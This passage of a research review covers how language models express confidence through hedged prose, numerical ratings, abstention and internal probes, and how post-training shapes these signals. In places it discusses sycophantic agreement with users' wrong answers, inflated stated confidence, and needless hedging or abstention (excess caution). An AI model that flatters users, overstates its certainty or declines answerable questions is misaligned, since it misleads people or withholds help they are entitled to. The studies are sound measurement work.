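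This experiment also shows how trained hedging could arise. The boost turned confident prose into hedged prose but left the number at 5, producing the disputed pattern in a single model. If post-training strengthened the same features on questions the model could answer, the model would hedge needlessly in prose while still giving high numbers. A test on everyday questions hints at this effect. When asked whether someone could start a fire using kindling, the boosted model weakened "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire". But the researchers strengthened the features themselves, and the study doesn't show that post-training does the same.

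### Does confidence drive the decision to answer?

If a model reports 90% confidence and then declines to answer, its choice conflicts with its stated confidence, and the choice might be the more reliable evidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested how the choice to answer or decline depends on confidence in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B.

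The models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded each model's token confidence in its chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on other questions. In a separate prompt, each model rated its confidence in its answer on ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

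In the first round, when it had to choose an answer, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. When a fifth option allowed it to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Token confidence from the first round predicted these choices much better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

To test for a causal link, the researchers changed Gemma's activations. They computed a direction by contrasting 25 questions where the model clearly preferred answering to abstaining with 25 where that preference was weaker. Moving the activations toward low confidence raised the abstention rate from 28.2% to 66.5%, and moving them toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

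This is good evidence that something in those activations controls the choice, but the direction doesn't measure only confidence. The researchers built it from the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so it also includes the model's inclination to abstain. In their statistical breakdown, 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26% from a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a choice.

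In a final test, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold *T*. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

where *C* is its token confidence in percent. At a confidence of 80%, *T* is about 46. A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer freely at any threshold below 80, but GPT-4o was already undecided at 46. Excess caution, if that is what this is, can therefore show up in choices as well as in prose. The prompt gave a reason for caution, though, since abstaining meant asking an all-knowing adviser for help.

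The choice to answer or abstain is another response format, and it also depends on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

In all four models, stated confidence and token confidence each predicted abstention, even after the researchers controlled for the other. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each seems to carry information about the choice that the other lacks.

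### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran pursued this difference in a later study with eight models. A model answered a question, rated its confidence, and was later shown its answer and asked whether to send it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know" instead. For each measure of confidence, the study computed

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

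A positive value means the measure predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. Stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt. Token confidence in the models that did not reason before answering averaged +0.015, which was not reliably different from zero.

A positive gap can arise without a special link between stated confidence and commitment. If a model sends every answer it rates above 70 and holds back the rest, its ratings predict its choices perfectly, even if they are only rough estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict and tested the remainder. If the ratings were just noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should predict neither the model's choice nor whether the answer was correct. In the models that did not reason first,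 the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same split. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had already found that a different Gemma model stores an evaluation of its answer at the token position just after the answer. Kumaran trained two simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations at that position. One predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt offering that choice, and the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two classifiers' directions were almost at right angles. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that did not overlap with token confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

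Kumaran describes stated confidence as a readout of how ready the model is to commit to an answer. Such confidence can still be sincere. People who are sincerely wrong also commit to answers they feel sure of, and their confidence would predict their choices better than it would predict whether they were right. The inference therefore depends on what "believes" means. If a model's belief is whatever best tracks the truth, token confidence was the better guide to it in the models that did not reason first. Stated confidence is the stronger candidate if belief is whatever guides the model's choices.

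These results also seem to conflict with the near-zero correlation that Ghosh and colleagues found between stated numbers and decisions to pass, but the numbers in that study hardly varied. Kumaran's models were far larger, and most of the tests on them used ten labelled levels instead of a number.

Neither of these abstention studies measured hedges in prose, so they don't show whether a model that writes "possibly X" is more likely to withhold X. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, where boosting the features behind "might" also produced some abstentions. In that model, hedging in prose and abstaining seem to share more mechanisms with each other than either shares with numerical confidence.

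### When probes and outputs disagree

Researchers can try to avoid the faults of each output format by reading the answer from the model's activations. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from answers already marked right or wrong. Probes often tell right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own output does, so some researchers have suggested that models represent the truth internally but output something else.

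Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this suggestion in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probabilities each model gave to possible answers with those from a probe, on yes-or-no questions, science questions and factual claims. The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, by less than one percentage point for GPT-J on the yes-or-no questions and by about 21 points on the factual claims.

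Most disagreements between the probe and the model's output did not look like hidden knowledge. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, so the probe's advantage was better calibration. In other cases, each did well on different questions. Averaging their probabilities was more accurate than using the probe alone in four of six comparisons, raising accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% for GPT-J on science questions. If the probe had just revealed what the model believed, adding the less accurate output should not have helped. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only for the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors.

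These two models had no post-training, so post-training isn't needed to explain a mismatch between a network's activations and its output, or between two kinds of output. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between activations and output to different routes from the activations to an answer, and a hedge and a number could also come from different routes.

Recent probe studies find that stated confidence is usually too high. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), probes on seven of eight post-trained models separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, while the models' average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. The stated numbers overstate the confidence that the activations support. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports the same kind of error in models that reason first. On one set of difficult factual questions, a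 Qwen model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.661. When the stated number is this inflated, a "possibly" in the prose may be closer to the activations than the number is.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* found that models' activations contained information about correctness that the models were not using when they stated their confidence as a number. The study trained models to state the confidence that a probe had read from their own activations. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this raised the ability of stated confidence to rank answers to between 91% and 115% of the probe's.

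Training on too narrow a set of examples can lose that information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often its repeated answers agreed. The first attempt excluded questions whose most common answer was wrong, and it failed because the remaining targets varied too little. The repaired version included 893 such questions among its 2,000. A model trained to state its confidence mainly on questions it gets right will tend to learn to give only high numbers.

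A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities without drawing on extra knowledge. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. Someone who knew these figures could correct the stated probabilities without looking inside the model, just as refitting corrects the meaning of a hedge.

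A probe may also find information that the model never uses. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a computation in progress was working from corrupted input. The activations contained a clear signal, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible. According to the paper, a probe can read a state successfully even if that state does not predict behavior. A probe's score therefore cannot prove whether a hedge reports the model's doubt or is empty. Testing that would require changing the activations the probe reads and seeing whether the hedge changes too.

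### Does a base model have the same direction?

Even if hedging has its own direction, concluding that post-training put the hedge there requires a comparison with the base model. Ji and colleagues looked for the direction only in post-trained models, and the features in Qwen3-4B also come from a post-trained model. A base model has to predict both hedged and plain sentences in human text, so it could easily have such a direction already.

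Du, Li and colleagues made this comparison for other properties in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed a direction for truth by subtracting average activations on false statements from those on true ones. This direction was very similar before and after post-training. In Llama, a truth probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the post-trained model as one trained on the post-trained model itself, with differences of less than 4 percentage points.

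The direction for refusing harmful requests behaved differently. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction only cut it to 95%, so post-training had changed the direction that controlled refusal. Du and colleagues did not look for a hedging direction, which could have behaved either way.

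Admissions of ignorance are closer to hedging, and they seem to use machinery from the base model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found features in the base versions of Gemma 2 that activate on names the model cannot recall facts about, such as Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. Boosting such a feature in the chat version made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown people and works, citing a lack of information. Boosting it also made the model refuse when asked about a well-known player. Removing the feature's direction from the chat model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

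Even if the direction exists in a base model, post-training could still be responsible for the hedging, because training can make a model use an existing mechanism more often. For example, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B comes to agree with a user's wrong answer. It identified two groups of ten attention heads each, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. The base model shared seven heads of one group and nine of the other. Post-training barely changed how the model retrieves answers but amplified the parts that carry the user's opinion.

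A similar study of hedging would have to measure how strongly each model activates the hedging direction on questions of known uncertainty. In the simplest case, the activation *H* depends on the uncertainty *u* as

$$H = a + b\,u.$$

If post-training raises *a* and leaves *b* unchanged, the model hedges more on everything, but it still hedges more when it is less certain. If *a* rises and *b* falls toward zero, post-training has replaced informative hedging with hedging that depends little on the model's uncertainty. The direction could exist in the base model in either case.

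Such a test would also avoid some of the problems with base models' replies. Ji and colleagues read the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, so a base model's failure to follow a format would not spoil the measurement of *H*. Researchers would still need a measure of *u* that works in both models, and they would need to remove refusals from the sample, because a model that always says "I don't know" would have a large *H* and an entropy of zero.
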